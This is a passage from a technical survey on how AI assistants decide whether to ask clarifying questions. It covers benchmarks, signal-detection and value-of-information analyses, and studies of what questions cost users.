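Every task in HiL-Bench has something missing, so it can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate, which requires complete requests as well. Zhang and colleagues built a test with both kinds, VagueBench, from over 100,000 queries that people had sent to a commercial assistant. They filtered out greetings, test messages, queries that depended on an earlier conversation, and queries with too little detail for any to be removed. This left 4,930 queries, about 5% of the total, with an average of 1.4 goals and 4.6 details each.

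A language model then wrote two less complete versions of each query. The "intent-vague" version obscures what the user wants done but keeps the details, so a request to summarise an article in five bullet points becomes a request to "work on" it in five bullet points. The "fully vague" version keeps little more than the topic. For example, a request for a Japanese restaurant near University Avenue in Palo Alto for a business dinner, at around $120 a head and with a private room, becomes "Palo Alto Japanese food". On average, the intent-vague versions keep 77% of the original information and the fully vague versions keep 19%.

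A simulated user holds the missing details. If the assistant asks about price, the user replies "around $120 per person". If it asks about something not on the list, the user gives a reply such as "you decide for me". The test set has 250 complete queries and both vague versions of each. Zhang and colleagues record whether the assistant's first reply is a question or an answer, how many hidden items it recovers per turn, and how well its final answer covers what the user wanted. A reply that answers first and adds an optional question at the end counts as an answer.

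None of the seven models asked a question on more than 9% of the intent-vague queries or 11% of the fully vague ones. GPT-5.4 asked on 1.6% and 10.8% respectively, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 8.8% and 8.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 2.4% and 3.6%. Two graduate students judged a sample of 100 vague queries and thought nearly all of them warranted a question. However, they could also see the complete queries. Their judgments therefore confirm that details were missing, but they are weaker evidence that someone who saw only the vague query would have asked.

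The ask rate on vague queries can be misleading without the ask rate on complete ones. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B a prompt that allowed it to ask a question when it thought one was necessary. Its ask rate rose from 2.0% to 47.2% on fully vague queries, but it also rose from 1.6% to 42.8% on complete ones. A version of the model that they trained to ask questions did so on 91.2% of the fully vague queries and 5.2% of the complete ones. *CLEAT* (2026) found something similar with another set of vague and complete instructions, on which methods with similar ask rates on vague instructions differed substantially in how often they made the right choice overall.

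### Separating sensitivity from willingness to ask

Signal-detection theory describes this comparison with two numbers. Suppose each request gives the model evidence, x, that a detail is missing. x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for complete requests and on a higher value, d′, for incomplete ones. The model asks whenever x is above a threshold, k.

The false-alarm rate is then the part of the first curve that lies above k, and the hit rate, the share of incomplete requests on which the model asks anything at all, is the part of the second curve above k. In standard deviations, these two rates are

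z(false-alarm rate) = −k
z(hit rate) = d′ − k.

Subtracting the first line from the second removes k and gives the formula for d′ used earlier:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Because k has dropped out, d′ does not depend on how ready the model is to ask. Dong and colleagues give the matching formula for readiness, the criterion:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

A positive c means that the model leans towards not asking, and a negative c means that it leans towards asking. For the prompted model, z(0.472) is −0.07 and z(0.428) is −0.18, so d′ is 0.11 and c is 0.13. Here are the same calculations for every version of Qwen3.5-27B in VagueBench, using the fully vague queries:

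| Version | Asks on fully vague queries | Asks on complete queries | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.09 | 2.10 |
| Prompt that allows questions | 47.2% | 42.8% | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Extra computation to estimate uncertainty before replying | 62.4% | 56.4% | 0.15 | −0.24 |
| Trained to imitate the best dialogues | 85.6% | 6.4% | 2.58 | 0.23 |
| Trained by comparing candidate questions | 91.2% | 5.2% | 2.98 | 0.14 |

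The prompt lowered c from 2.10 to 0.13 but barely changed d′, so it raised recall by making the model ask more often whether or not a question was needed. The fully trained model has practically the same c as the prompted one, and so about the same threshold for asking, but the two differ in how well they can tell when a question is needed.

The small d′ values are indistinguishable from zero. With 250 queries of each kind, the unprompted model asked on five vague queries and four complete ones. The prompted model asked 4.4 percentage points more often on vague queries than on complete ones, a difference of about one standard error. On the intent-vague queries, it asked less often (38.4%) than on the complete ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the prompt's effect that the untrained model already had the ability to draw out missing information and was suppressing it. Their figures show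 that the model could ask more questions than it did unprompted, but not that it could tell which queries needed one.

The trained model's d′ of about 3 also needs some caution, because the training queries lost their details in the same way as the test queries. Length alone can't have given the vague ones away, since d′ is still 2.8 on the intent-vague versions, which keep their details. But the trained model did much worse on AmbigQA, the collection of factual questions that Su and Cardie used. There it asked on 16.3% of the ambiguous questions, up from 1.1% before training, and its F1 score for choosing between asking and answering was 26.3%. The false-alarm rate follows from these figures if the share of ambiguous questions, s, is known:

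F1 = 2 × s × hit rate / [s + s × hit rate + (1 − s) × false-alarm rate].

If s is 57.5%, as in Su and Cardie's sample, the false-alarm rate is about 10% and d′ is about 0.3. That is no better than the 0.5 calculated from their figures for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On this estimate, training made the model more likely to ask about an unfamiliar kind of gap but gave it little ability to detect one.

### Do prompts only move the threshold?

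Other research fits the VagueBench result. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same formulas to refusals, with unsafe requests as the signal and a refusal as the response. It finds that system prompts change a model's overall tendency to refuse more than its ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones. Still, some prompts seem to help models tell complete requests from incomplete ones.

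*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on data-science tasks in complete and incomplete versions. In 51 tasks the incomplete version hid which quantity to predict, and in 61 it hid how the predictions would be scored. Models could ask one question before starting a task. A permissive prompt stated only this, while a strict prompt added that they should ask only if they could not solve the task from the instructions and the data, and that unnecessary questions would be penalized.

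Some of the rates were 0% or 100%, for which z is infinite. A standard correction, which *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* also uses, adds half a case to the count and one to the total, so that 0 out of 51 becomes 0.5/52, or about 1%. With that correction, these are the figures for three of the models:

| Model and hidden detail | Permissive prompt: asks on incomplete / complete tasks | d′ | Strict prompt: asks on incomplete / complete tasks | d′ |
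|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, what to predict | 94% / 65% | 1.1 | 33% / 4% | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, how scored | 100% / 33% | 2.8 | 70% / 0% | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, what to predict | 98% / 88% | 0.7 | 96% / 2% | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, how scored | 95% / 95% | 0.0 | 16% / 5% | 0.6 |

In the first two rows, the threshold for asking changes but sensitivity does not. GPT-5.4 stopped asking most of the needed questions as well as the unnecessary ones. But under the strict prompt, Gemini 3 Flash stopped asking on nearly all complete tasks with a stated target and kept asking on nearly all tasks where the target was hidden. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano also distinguished these two kinds of task better under the strict prompt. Stoisser and colleagues conclude that wording changes how often agents ask but does not make them reliably sensitive to missing information. This seems too pessimistic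 for the hidden target, but it holds for the hidden scoring rule, where four of the five models asked on at most 16% of incomplete tasks under the strict prompt.

One likely reason is that the strict prompt gave a test for when to ask, while the permissive one only allowed questions. The needless questions under the permissive prompt fit this explanation. On complete tasks with a stated target, 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's questions were about style. On complete tasks with a stated scoring rule, 85% of Gemini 3 Flash's questions asked for help the answerer couldn't give, such as modelling advice. An agent that treats a question as a chance to get advice will ask every time if asking carries no penalty, and its d′ will then be zero even if it can tell when information is missing. For the same reason, d′ estimates are poor when the rates of asking are near 0% or 100%.

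The criterion, c, is harder to compare across tests because, as Dong and colleagues point out, it depends on each test's mix of examples. A value of zero on one test may not mean the same as zero on another. To get round this, they wrote questions about using a tool in a physical situation, such as a humidifier in a dry room, where a rule computes how much the tool would help. Across 44 open models, sensitivity rose with size within a model family, but size did not determine readiness to act. Two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model fell on opposite sides of the neutral point.

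### Combined scores that reward guessing

Stoisser and colleagues combine the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F into a single score:

2 × H × (1 − F) / (H + 1 − F).

On this measure, an agent that always asks or never asks scores 0, one that tosses a coin scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. On VagueBench, the unprompted Qwen model scores 0.04 and the prompted one 0.52, which overstates the improvement because d′ hardly changed.

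Scoring tasks in pairs lowers the reward for guessing. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one respect, such as a missing name. The agent should complete one task in each pair and hold back on the other, by asking or refusing, and it earns credit only if it gets both right. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability p gets both right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%, and one that always acts or always refuses gets 0%. The best of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and 13 models got fewer than half. Missing details are only one of the benchmark's eight reasons to hold back, so the score measures more than asking.

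The transcripts also show Claude Opus 4.7 making both errors. It asked for a customer's account number when the request already contained the order number it needed. In another task, it cleared a user's history without first finding out what the user meant by "clear". Raising or lowering its threshold for asking would correct one of these mistakes but could make the other more common.

### When few requests have a gap

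As the earlier example of twenty requests showed, precision also depends on the base rate, the share of incoming requests that have a gap. If the base rate is b, and the assistant asks at most one question per request, then

precision = b × H / [b × H + (1 − b) × F].

For simplicity this counts every question on an incomplete request as a needed one. With the trained model's rates, H = 91.2% and F = 5.2%, a thousand requests would give:

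| Requests with a gap | Needed questions | Unnecessary questions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 456 | 26 | 95% |
| 20% | 182 | 42 | 81% |
| 5% | 46 | 49 | 48% |
| 1% | 9 | 51 | 15% |

When 5% of requests have a gap, about half of the model's questions are unnecessary, even though it asks about only one in nineteen complete requests. At the same base rate, the prompted model would ask 430 questions per thousand requests, about 406 of them unnecessary. Its precision would be 5.5%, barely above the 5% expected from picking requests at random.

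Which row applies depends on what counts as a gap. If over half of real queries lack critical information, as Zhang and colleagues found, needless questions would be a minor problem for the trained model. The share of queries with gaps would be much lower if the assistant could look up the user's town and calendar, or if only omissions that spoil the result counted. The false-alarm rate could also be higher in practice than in the test, because VagueBench's complete queries were filtered to keep those that a competent assistant could answer well without asking anything. Many everyday requests are less explicit but still complete enough to act on.

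### Sensible questions that the record does not contain

All these scores depend on the designers' list of missing details. Suppose a user writes that she is 30, has 200 mg ibuprofen tablets and wants to know how many she can take for a headache. A filter might well pass this query as complete, and the designers might then hide her age and the strength of the tablets. Asking whether she takes other medicines could reveal that she takes naproxen, which generally shouldn't be combined with ibuprofen. But an assistant that asked this would get a vague reply and no credit on the edited query, and the question would count as a false alarm on the original.

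VagueBench can make the opposite error, because it treats everything the designers removed as missing information, including details that would hardly have changed the answer. HiL-Bench is less prone to both errors. Its obstacles have to prevent a correct solution, and at least one model could solve nearly all the tasks once it had the registered answers, so few unregistered questions can have been necessary. Some may still have been reasonable, given what the agent knew when it asked.

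Scores also depend on how a test handles combined questions. If an assistant asks "Which town, and what is your budget?", the simulated user in VagueBench answers both parts, while the HiL-Bench tool answers at most one. Combining questions therefore looks efficient in VagueBench but wasteful in HiL-Bench.

### Equal scores for unequal harm

Ask-F1 gives precision and recall equal weight. An agent with 80% recall and 40% precision scores 53%, the same as one with 40% recall and 80% precision. For a dinner booking, many people would prefer the second agent, which asks fewer unnecessary questions but leaves a few details for the user to correct later. For medicines, the first is better because the second would miss three gaps in five. The formula doesn't account for how much each error matters, so choosing between the two agents requires a separate estimate of how harmful a missed gap and an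 unnecessary question would be.

### Simulated users who always answer

The simulated users in these tests are also more helpful than real people. In VagueBench, a simulated user that has a hidden detail gives it in full whenever the assistant asks for it. Zhang and colleagues note that real users give partial answers, change the subject or refuse to elaborate, and that their reported gains are therefore probably an upper bound. Stoisser and colleagues used an answerer that is always available and truthful. In HiL-Bench, an agent gets a prompt answer to its next question no matter how many "irrelevant question" replies it has already received. Precision counts those wasted questions, but it doesn't measure when a person would have stopped replying.

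A simulated user can also be unhelpful in ways that a real user would not be. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of the simulated users' answers added details that were absent from the task, and 9% contradicted the task. Runs with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others. In the runs with contradictory answers, a sensible question may have made the result worse because the simulated user answered it wrongly.

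## Calculating whether a question is worth asking

Decision theory can be used to weigh the harm of overlooking missing information against the burden of asking a question, which Ask-F1 does not do. The calculation compares the best result the assistant can expect if it acts now with the best result if it asks first. The difference is the most that the question is worth.

### The value of an answer

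The decision theorist Ronald Howard set out this comparison in *Information Value Theory* (1966). In his example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its rivals' lowest bid. Howard imagined a clairvoyant who could reveal that bid, and worked out the most the company should pay to learn it. This amount is the company's expected profit if it bids after learning the rival bid, minus its expected profit if it bids without knowing it.

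For an assistant, the user takes the place of the clairvoyant, and the value of a question is

value of information = Σ P(y) × max U(a | y) − max U(a).

Here y is a possible answer and P(y) is the chance of getting it. U(a) is how good a result the assistant expects from action a given what it knows now, U(a | y) is the same expectation after it hears y, and "max" picks the best action in each case. In theory, the question's value can't be negative, because the assistant can always ignore the answer. The question is worth asking if its value exceeds the burden of asking it.

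Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), applied this kind of reasoning to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and helped to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment, using a text classifier that had learned from about 1,000 messages. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or go ahead and fill in the appointment. Each option has one utility (a score from 0 to 1) if the user wants an appointment and another if not. These utilities are illustrative:

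| | The user wants an appointment | The user does not |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Fill in the appointment | 1.0 | 0.0 |

If g is the probability that the user wants an appointment, doing nothing has an expected score of 1 − 0.8g, asking has 0.8 + 0.1g, and filling in the appointment has g. Asking is best when g is between 22% and 89%. Below that range the program should do nothing, and above it the program should fill in the appointment. If the user is busy and an unwanted question scores 0.5 instead of 0.8, the range narrows to 42–83%. LookOut came with default scores, but users could change them or set the two thresholds themselves.

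### A rule for a single question

Decisions about a missing detail are often simpler than this, because the assistant has an obvious default assumption and one thing to ask. Four numbers are then enough:

- p, the chance that the default assumption is wrong
- r, the chance that the question brings a usable answer
- L, the loss that the right answer would avoid if the default is wrong
- c, the cost of asking

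If the assistant acts on the default, it expects to lose p × L. If it asks first, it risks that loss only when it gets no usable answer, so it expects to lose (1 − r) × p × L, plus the cost c. Subtracting one from the other shows that it should ask when

p × r × L > c.

The rule assumes that people are as likely to give a usable answer when the default is wrong as when it is right. It also assumes that an assistant that doesn't ask will act on the default silently. If the assistant could instead look the detail up or add a line of warning, L should include only the loss that a question would prevent and those alternatives would not.

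### The dinner time, a memo's font and a medicine

The numbers below are illustrative, and the losses and costs are in minutes of the user's time.

| Missing detail | Default assumption | p | r | L | p × r × L | c | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of a dinner for eight | Half past seven | 40% | 95% | 15 | 5.7 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Font of a memo | The usual one | 30% | 70% | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.5 | No |
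| Medicine that interacts with ibuprofen | None | 2% | 90% | 500 | 9 | 0.5 | Yes |

For the dinner, L is the time it takes to change the booking and write to the guests again. The estimate can be very inaccurate without changing the decision, because the question would still be worth asking if its value were a tenth as large.

Changing a font takes about fifteen seconds, and r is low because many people would reply that they don't mind. No amount of uncertainty could justify asking about it. Even if the default were certain to be wrong and the user were certain to state a preference, the question would take thirty seconds and save only fifteen.

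The medicine is the opposite case, since the default is right 98% of the time. Taking two interacting medicines usually does no serious harm, so the table uses a 1% chance of an illness that takes up 50,000 minutes of the user's time, or about five weeks. That makes L 500 minutes. If a one-line warning about other medicines could prevent two-thirds of this harm, the question would be worth three minutes instead of nine, which is still six times the time it takes.

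### Why high stakes justify asking on slight suspicion

Rearranging the rule gives the smallest p at which a question pays for itself:

p* = c / (r × L).

p* is 0.5/450, or about one in 900, for the medicine and about one in 29 for the dinner time. An assistant that is 99% sure of each default should therefore ask about the medicine but not about the dinner time.

Signal-detection theory shows how often such an assistant would end up asking. If a share b of users take an interacting medicine, and the wording of each request gives evidence x as in the previous section, then the best threshold for asking is

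k = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln [ (1 − b)/b × p*/(1 − p*) ].

When b is 2% and the hints are weak (d′ = 1), k is −2.4, and the assistant would ask 99% of the users who take no such medicine and nearly all of those who do. When the hints are stronger (d′ = 3), k is 0.5, and the assistant would ask only 30% of the users who don't take the medicine and still 99% of those who do. So recall-oriented asking is the right policy when a miss would be very harmful and the assistant can't tell who is at risk.

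L is hard to estimate for rare harms, which weakens this argument. Almost any question passes the test if someone imagines a bad enough outcome, and imagining many such outcomes leads to a long list of questions.

### Why asking everything defeats itself

Suppose 3% of the people still in the conversation leave at each question. The fraction remaining after n questions is then 0.97ⁿ, which is 74% after ten questions, 54% after twenty and 30% after forty. If the medicine question comes first, 97% of people stay to answer it, but only 30% do if it comes fortieth. The rest leave without the warning that the questions were meant to provide.

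Each question may pass the test on its own and still make the total worse. Say that an answer given without any questions is worth 20 minutes to the user, and each question adds one minute of value for those who stay. The average value per person who started is then

0.97ⁿ × (20 + n).

The expected value peaks at 22.2 minutes with 13 questions and falls to 17.7 minutes with 40, which is worse than asking nothing. The expected time lost by asking a question, c, therefore has to include the chance that the user leaves multiplied by what the user would lose. If the answer is worth 20 minutes and there is a 3% chance that the user leaves, this adds 0.6 minutes to c, more than the half-minute it takes to reply.

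The 3% rate is an assumption, and a constant rate probably overstates how many people quit late in a long list of questions, because the impatient people quit first. Still, the calculation shows that an assistant should ask its most valuable questions first and stop well before it runs out of questions that would be worth asking on their own. Later sections give measurements of the burden of asking and of refusal rates.

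The cost of a question also depends on what else the person is doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) splits this cost into the interruption, the time spent answering and the delay while the task waits. In its model, several agents share one person, who can answer only one question at a time, so each question also delays the others. The paper proves that no policy that treats each task separately is always optimal. In simulations, its policy, which estimates how much pairs of tasks delay each other, reduced total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

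Models respond to descriptions of how expensive a user's time is. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that its user was a supervisor waiting for questions in a live session, or that the user was an executive, whose time was more expensive. The agent reached 64.9% of the tasks' checkpoints with the supervisor and 56% with the executive, but its gain per question was higher with the executive, at 0.13% compared with 0.09%.

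### Information that makes no difference

Many methods for choosing questions use information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty. If H is the entropy of the assistant's beliefs, measured in bits, then

information gain = H(now) − expected H(after the answer).

Information gain does not account for how the assistant will use the answer. Suppose a user asks for the maximum dose of ibuprofen and is equally likely to have a headache, a toothache or period pain. Asking which one they have removes log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, of uncertainty. Asking whether they take an interacting medicine, when 2% of people do, removes an average of 0.14 bits. The first question therefore has about eleven times the information gain, although the maximum dose is the same for all three pains and the answer would not change the assistant's advice.

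According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), an answer has no positive information value if it doesn't change the assistant's beliefs, what it has permission to do, or how good its possible actions are. Permission matters for bookings. The answer to "May I pay the £80 deposit?" might tell the assistant nothing new about the restaurant or the guests, but the assistant can't properly pay without a yes.

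An answer can also change how good the result is without changing what the assistant should do. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built 43 planning tasks in which a person knows facts that are missing from the agent's records. In one task, the agent plans a blend of sweets. The price of glucose syrup has changed since it was recorded, which lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800. The best blend is the same at either price, so there is no point in asking about it, whereas the price of maltose does change the best blend.

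To put a number on each hidden fact, the researchers had a program find the plan whose worse case is least bad when the agent does not know whether the fact holds:

Δ = min over plans of max (loss if the fact does not hold, loss if it does).

If one plan is best in both cases, Δ is zero. Δ is based on the worst case rather than on probabilities, so it differs from the value of information, but both are zero when the answer would not change the decision. Tang and colleagues then gave many of the important facts a "twin", a similar fact about another object whose Δ is zero. For example, the best plan depends on whether one minibus must be back by 10:00, but not on whether another must be back by 10:40.

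Current models barely distinguish facts that matter from matching facts that don't. Before submitting a first plan, the three models that asked regularly learned 39% to 52% of the important facts and 32% to 41% of the unimportant ones. On most of the large tasks, they no longer favored the important facts. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11 questions per task there but learned only 37% of the important facts.

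### How REVOIR decides

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, turned the calculation into a procedure called REVOIR, which needs no extra training. A language model supplies every quantity in it. In the version for answering questions, REVOIR goes through these steps at each turn:

1. The model writes five guesses about what the user means and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR scales the scores so that they add up to 1 and treats them as probabilities.
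2. The model drafts an answer and rates how well it would serve the user under each guess. The weighted average, minus a cost for length, is the value of acting now.
3. The model writes five possible questions. For each one, it imagines the user's reply under each guess, revises its guesses, drafts a new answer and rates that. The average, minus the cost of the question and the reply, is the value of asking.
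4. If the user will be able to correct a wrong answer, REVOIR adds the expected benefit of a correction to the value of acting. It takes the chance of a correction to be 1 minus the probability of the likeliest guess.
5. REVOIR asks the best question if asking has the higher value, and otherwise gives the answer.

Suppose the assistant thinks "for eight" in a booking request means eight people with 80% probability and eight o'clock with 20%. A right booking scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and having to answer a question or make a correction lowers the score by 0.05. If the first booking is final, booking for eight people without asking has an expected score of 0.80 and asking first has 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, so the assistant should ask. If the user can correct the booking, the expected score without asking rises to 0.80 + 0.20 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.99, so the assistant should book without asking. The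 score is higher because only users whose request the assistant misread have to make a correction, whereas every user would have to answer a question. This assumes that undoing a wrong booking loses nothing beyond the 0.05 for the correction.

### Results on ambiguous questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, each with a list of what the user might have meant. The test used a simulated user, and a language model scored the final answer from 0 to 1. In one version the assistant's first answer ended the conversation, and in the other the user could correct it. REVOIR had a budget for the number of words the user would read and write, and it did not penalize messages within that budget.

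For comparison, the researchers ran a version of REVOIR that maximizes information gain instead, and ReAct, a common method in which the model reasons in writing and decides for itself whether to ask. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model:

| Method | Questions, first answer final | Score | Questions, corrections allowed | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, smallest budget | 1.9 | 0.54 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.56 |
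| REVOIR, largest budget | 5.6 | 0.55 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.56 |
| Information gain, smallest budget | 2.0 | 0.53 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| Information gain, largest budget | 9.1 | 0.54 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 0.56 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.54 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Answering at once | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |

When users could make corrections, REVOIR asked roughly half as many questions at every budget. The other two methods did not adapt this way. The total number of questions and corrections also fell at every budget except the smallest, where it rose from 1.9 to 2.2.

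The scores are so close that, for this model, the benefit is fewer questions rather than better answers. With GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR also scored higher than every version of ReAct when the first answer was final. The methods based on uncertainty came close to REVOIR only by asking 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

Adapting to corrections relies on users explaining what was wrong. The researchers told their simulated user to write a sentence that pointed the assistant towards the right meaning, but real users may leave out that information. When Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the person with the missing facts, 43% of replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it. However, real users may need to correct the assistant less often than the simulated user did. In a small check by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, people agreed with the simulated user's rejection of an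 answer in only 8 of 18 cases.

The researchers also made the simulated user inattentive, so that 20% of its replies were brush-offs such as "I don't remember exactly." REVOIR did not account for this but still had the highest score when the first answer was final. When corrections were allowed on the small Llama model, it came within 0.004 of the information-gain version's score and asked about half as many questions. In further tests with that model, as brush-offs rose from 30% to 90% of replies, both versions held up better than ReAct. The simulated user never left, however, so these tests cover a low r but not the attrition calculated above.

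### More reasoning, fewer questions

Letting a model reason for longer may not make it better at noticing when it should ask. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4-mini under ReAct, it asked for very few clarifications at any setting above "low", and its scores rose only slightly and unevenly. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers think the models use the extra computation to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether to ask.

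Assistants sometimes do better by answering without asking a question. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered immediately with more than minimal reasoning, it beat every method that asked questions, including REVOIR. For example, when asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from several film and television versions, which covered whichever one the user meant. The scoring favoured such answers because it did not penalize length. In principle, though, the calculation should still include them as an option, so that a question is worth asking only if it does better than they would.

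### Results on household tasks

The second test, ADAPT, gives an agent cooking tasks in a simulated house with over 230 objects. The user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first, and the agent's score is the share it satisfies. Given examples of some users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 59% of those users' preferences and 56% of other users' preferences. A model trained to ask questions on this task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without examples, REVOIR scored about as well as an agent that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions.

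With the examples, REVOIR scored about six percentage points higher than the agent that always asked. That agent collected far more answers, so REVOIR's lead can't come only from its choice of when to ask. Part of the lead probably comes from the examples, and part from keeping an explicit list of guesses about the user and updating it after each reply.

### An earlier method and its errors

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, January 2026) describes a simpler method, published eight months before REVOIR. A model assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possibilities, such as 15 diseases. For each question on another fixed list, it estimates the chance of each answer and how that answer would change its probabilities. The agent asks the question with the highest value of information minus c, and stops when no question's result is above zero. Unlike this method, REVOIR writes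 its own guesses and questions and allows for corrections.

The researchers tested it on guessing animals, diagnosing diseases, recommending flights, and shopping. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the alternatives to each task and cost. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. The table gives Gemini 2.5 Flash's total utility on the animal and disease tasks combined, where a correct animal guess earned 1 point and a correct diagnosis earned 10.

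| Cost per question | Value-of-information method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0.00 (asking nothing) |

An agent that asks only when the expected gain exceeds the cost should not, on average, do worse than one that never asks. In the last row it did worse by almost a point, so it must have overestimated what the answers were worth. The error probably came from diagnosis, where Dong and colleagues found the model's probabilities less reliable than for animals and where each right answer earned ten times as much. The upper rows suggest that this overestimation would matter less if c were low.

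Both methods look only one question ahead, so they can miss a question that becomes valuable only after another has been answered. In the minibus task, a rule limiting each ride to 25 minutes had a Δ of zero for an agent that knew only the records, but 0.14 for an agent that knew all the other hidden facts. Other answers can also make a valuable question almost worthless. The Δ for one minibus's 10:00 deadline fell from 0.35 for the first agent to 0.01 for the second.

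### Answers that go unused

The calculation counts the full benefit of an answer as soon as it arrives, but a model may get the answer and still produce a wrong result. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, trained two small models on conversations about company accounts, in which some questions left out a year or a product. Before training, the models asked for clarification on 0.3% and 5% of the ambiguous turns. Afterwards they asked on 68% and 71%. But when they asked, the Llama model's final answers were right only 28% of the time, and the Qwen model's only 18%.

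These figures don't isolate the models' use of answers as well as the paper's title suggests. If a model asked the wrong question, the simulated user replied "irrelevant", and the result still counted as an answering failure. The models also answered only 38% and 36% of questions correctly when no information was missing. Still, a developer who measured only whether the models asked at the right times would have concluded that they did very well.

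The rule can allow for this with one more factor, u, the chance that the assistant makes proper use of a usable answer:

p × r × u × L > c.

With u at 28%, the value of the dinner question falls from 5.7 minutes to 1.6, but the question is still worth asking. A question worth one minute to a perfect assistant would be worth about 17 seconds, less than the half-minute it takes to answer, so it would no longer be worth asking.

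An extra turn of conversation can make a model's answers worse, which the theory rules out for an ideal reasoner. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions for programming, arithmetic and other tasks into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, the average score was 65%, compared with 90% when the models had the whole instruction at the start. Scores dropped even in two-turn conversations. The models tended to guess missing details early, offer a full solution too soon, and then keep it when later details contradicted it.

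This partly supports asking sooner. The users kept supplying details whether or not the model asked, and much of the damage came from solutions the models offered before they had enough information. An assistant that waits to learn the town and the hour before proposing a restaurant is less likely to make a wrong proposal and then stick to it.

Newer models also recover better, at least on small problems. In tests by Tang and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol's first plans on the easiest tasks had an average loss of 0.18, where 0 is the best plan and 1 is a plan that can't be carried out. After up to two rounds in which the user rejected a plan and the model revised it, the loss fell to 0.01. On most of the large tasks, it fell only from 0.88 to 0.82, although it was 0.07 when the model received every fact at the start.

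## What questions cost the people who are asked

In the previous section's examples, each question took half a minute of the user's time. That figure was a guess, and it left out the interruption and the delay that Wang, Liu and Wang include in their model. People can also lose confidence in an assistant that asks poor questions, and they may have to reveal private facts to answer.

| Part of the cost | How an experimenter could observe it | Example |
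|---|---|---|
| Reading and answering | Seconds from question to reply | The host types "half past seven" |
| Interruption | Time needed to get back to other work | The question reaches the host in a meeting |
| Delay | Time the task stands still | Someone else takes the last table for eight |
| Lost confidence | Fewer replies to later questions, lower ratings | After two questions about seating, the host ignores one about allergies |
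| Disclosure | Refusals, false answers, reported discomfort | The ibuprofen user has to mention a pregnancy |

Experiments with search engines and a simulated shop have measured answering time and, less directly, lost confidence. They provide little evidence about interruption or delay, because the participants were already at the screen and had nothing else to do. They also don't cover disclosure, since the questions were about things like airports, films and assigned products. The studies used templates or hand-written questions and predate today's chat assistants.

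### Answering time in a shopping experiment

Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, built a system that finds a product by asking questions about it. Each participant chose a familiar Amazon category, and the system assigned them a product from it and showed them a picture and description. After the product disappeared from the screen, the system asked about one word at a time, and the participant answered yes, no or not sure to whether the word was relevant to the product. After each answer, the participant saw the next question and pictures of the sixteen most likely products. Participants could stop at any time.

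For one group of 53 people, the system replaced wrong answers with the right ones from the product description. For another group of 48, it used the answers as given.

| | Wrong answers corrected | Answers used as given |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per product, mean | 11.4 | 21 |
| Questions answered per product, median | 7 | 14 |
| Median time per answer | 5.0 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Share of answers that were wrong | 17% | 12% |
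| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |

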